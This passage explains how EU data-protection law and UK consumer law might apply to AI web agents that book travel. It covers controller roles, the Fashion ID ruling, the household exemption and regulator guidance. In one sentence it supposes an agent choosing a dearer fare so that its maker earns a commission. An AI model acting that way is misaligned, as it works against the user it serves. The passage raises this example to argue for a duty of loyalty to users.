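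Most duties under these rules fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. A processor only handles the data on a controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its general 2020 guidelines that these roles depend on who makes the decisions in practice, regardless of the contract's terms. The guidelines weren't written for AI agents.

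In the Lisbon booking, the airline is the controller for the passport details it receives and needs for the ticket. The law probably doesn't apply to the traveller, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent, which is probably a controller when it decides how long to keep screenshots or whether to train models on them. The company's role is less clear when the agent itself decides which travel site should get the traveller's name and date of birth. She chose the purpose, a web page may have influenced the choice of site, and the company designed the agent that made that choice.

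In the 2019 Fashion ID case, the EU's highest court considered a clothing shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop shared responsibility for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By analogy, an agent's provider might be responsible for sending a passport number to a fraudulent booking site, but not for the thief's later use of it. Courts haven't settled whether the analogy holds when the user asked the agent to make the booking.

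The household exemption may leave a user free to show an agent other people's messages, such as the organiser's emails or a family's group chat, but the agent's provider needs its own lawful basis for processing them. The organiser and the relatives have no agreement with that provider. This supports Whittaker's complaint about agents that read Signal messages, even if the agent keeps the messages secure.

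National regulators in the EU have begun to address agents directly. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority published guidance for organisations that use agentic AI to process personal data. The same month, the Dutch authority warned people not to use OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data, which is similar to the Australian Signals Directorate's advice for individuals.

Consumer bodies have said less about who should bear losses. Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, has worked with Stanford University on "loyal agents", which act in their user's interest rather than that of a shop or the company that built them. A duty of loyalty would fill a gap in payment law, because an agent that picks a $300 fare over a $180 one to earn its maker a commission has stayed within its mandate. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in March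 2026 that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, as they are for their employees, though this mostly concerns the agents that shops use to deal with customers.

For an agent that works for the customer, the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 may be more useful. A company that sells a service to consumers must perform it with reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude that duty in its terms. If a court treated a paid web agent as such a service, the traveller with a ticket for the wrong week could claim against the agent's provider. She would have to prove that the provider hadn't taken reasonable care, which could be difficult because the provider holds most of the evidence about how it built and tested the agent.
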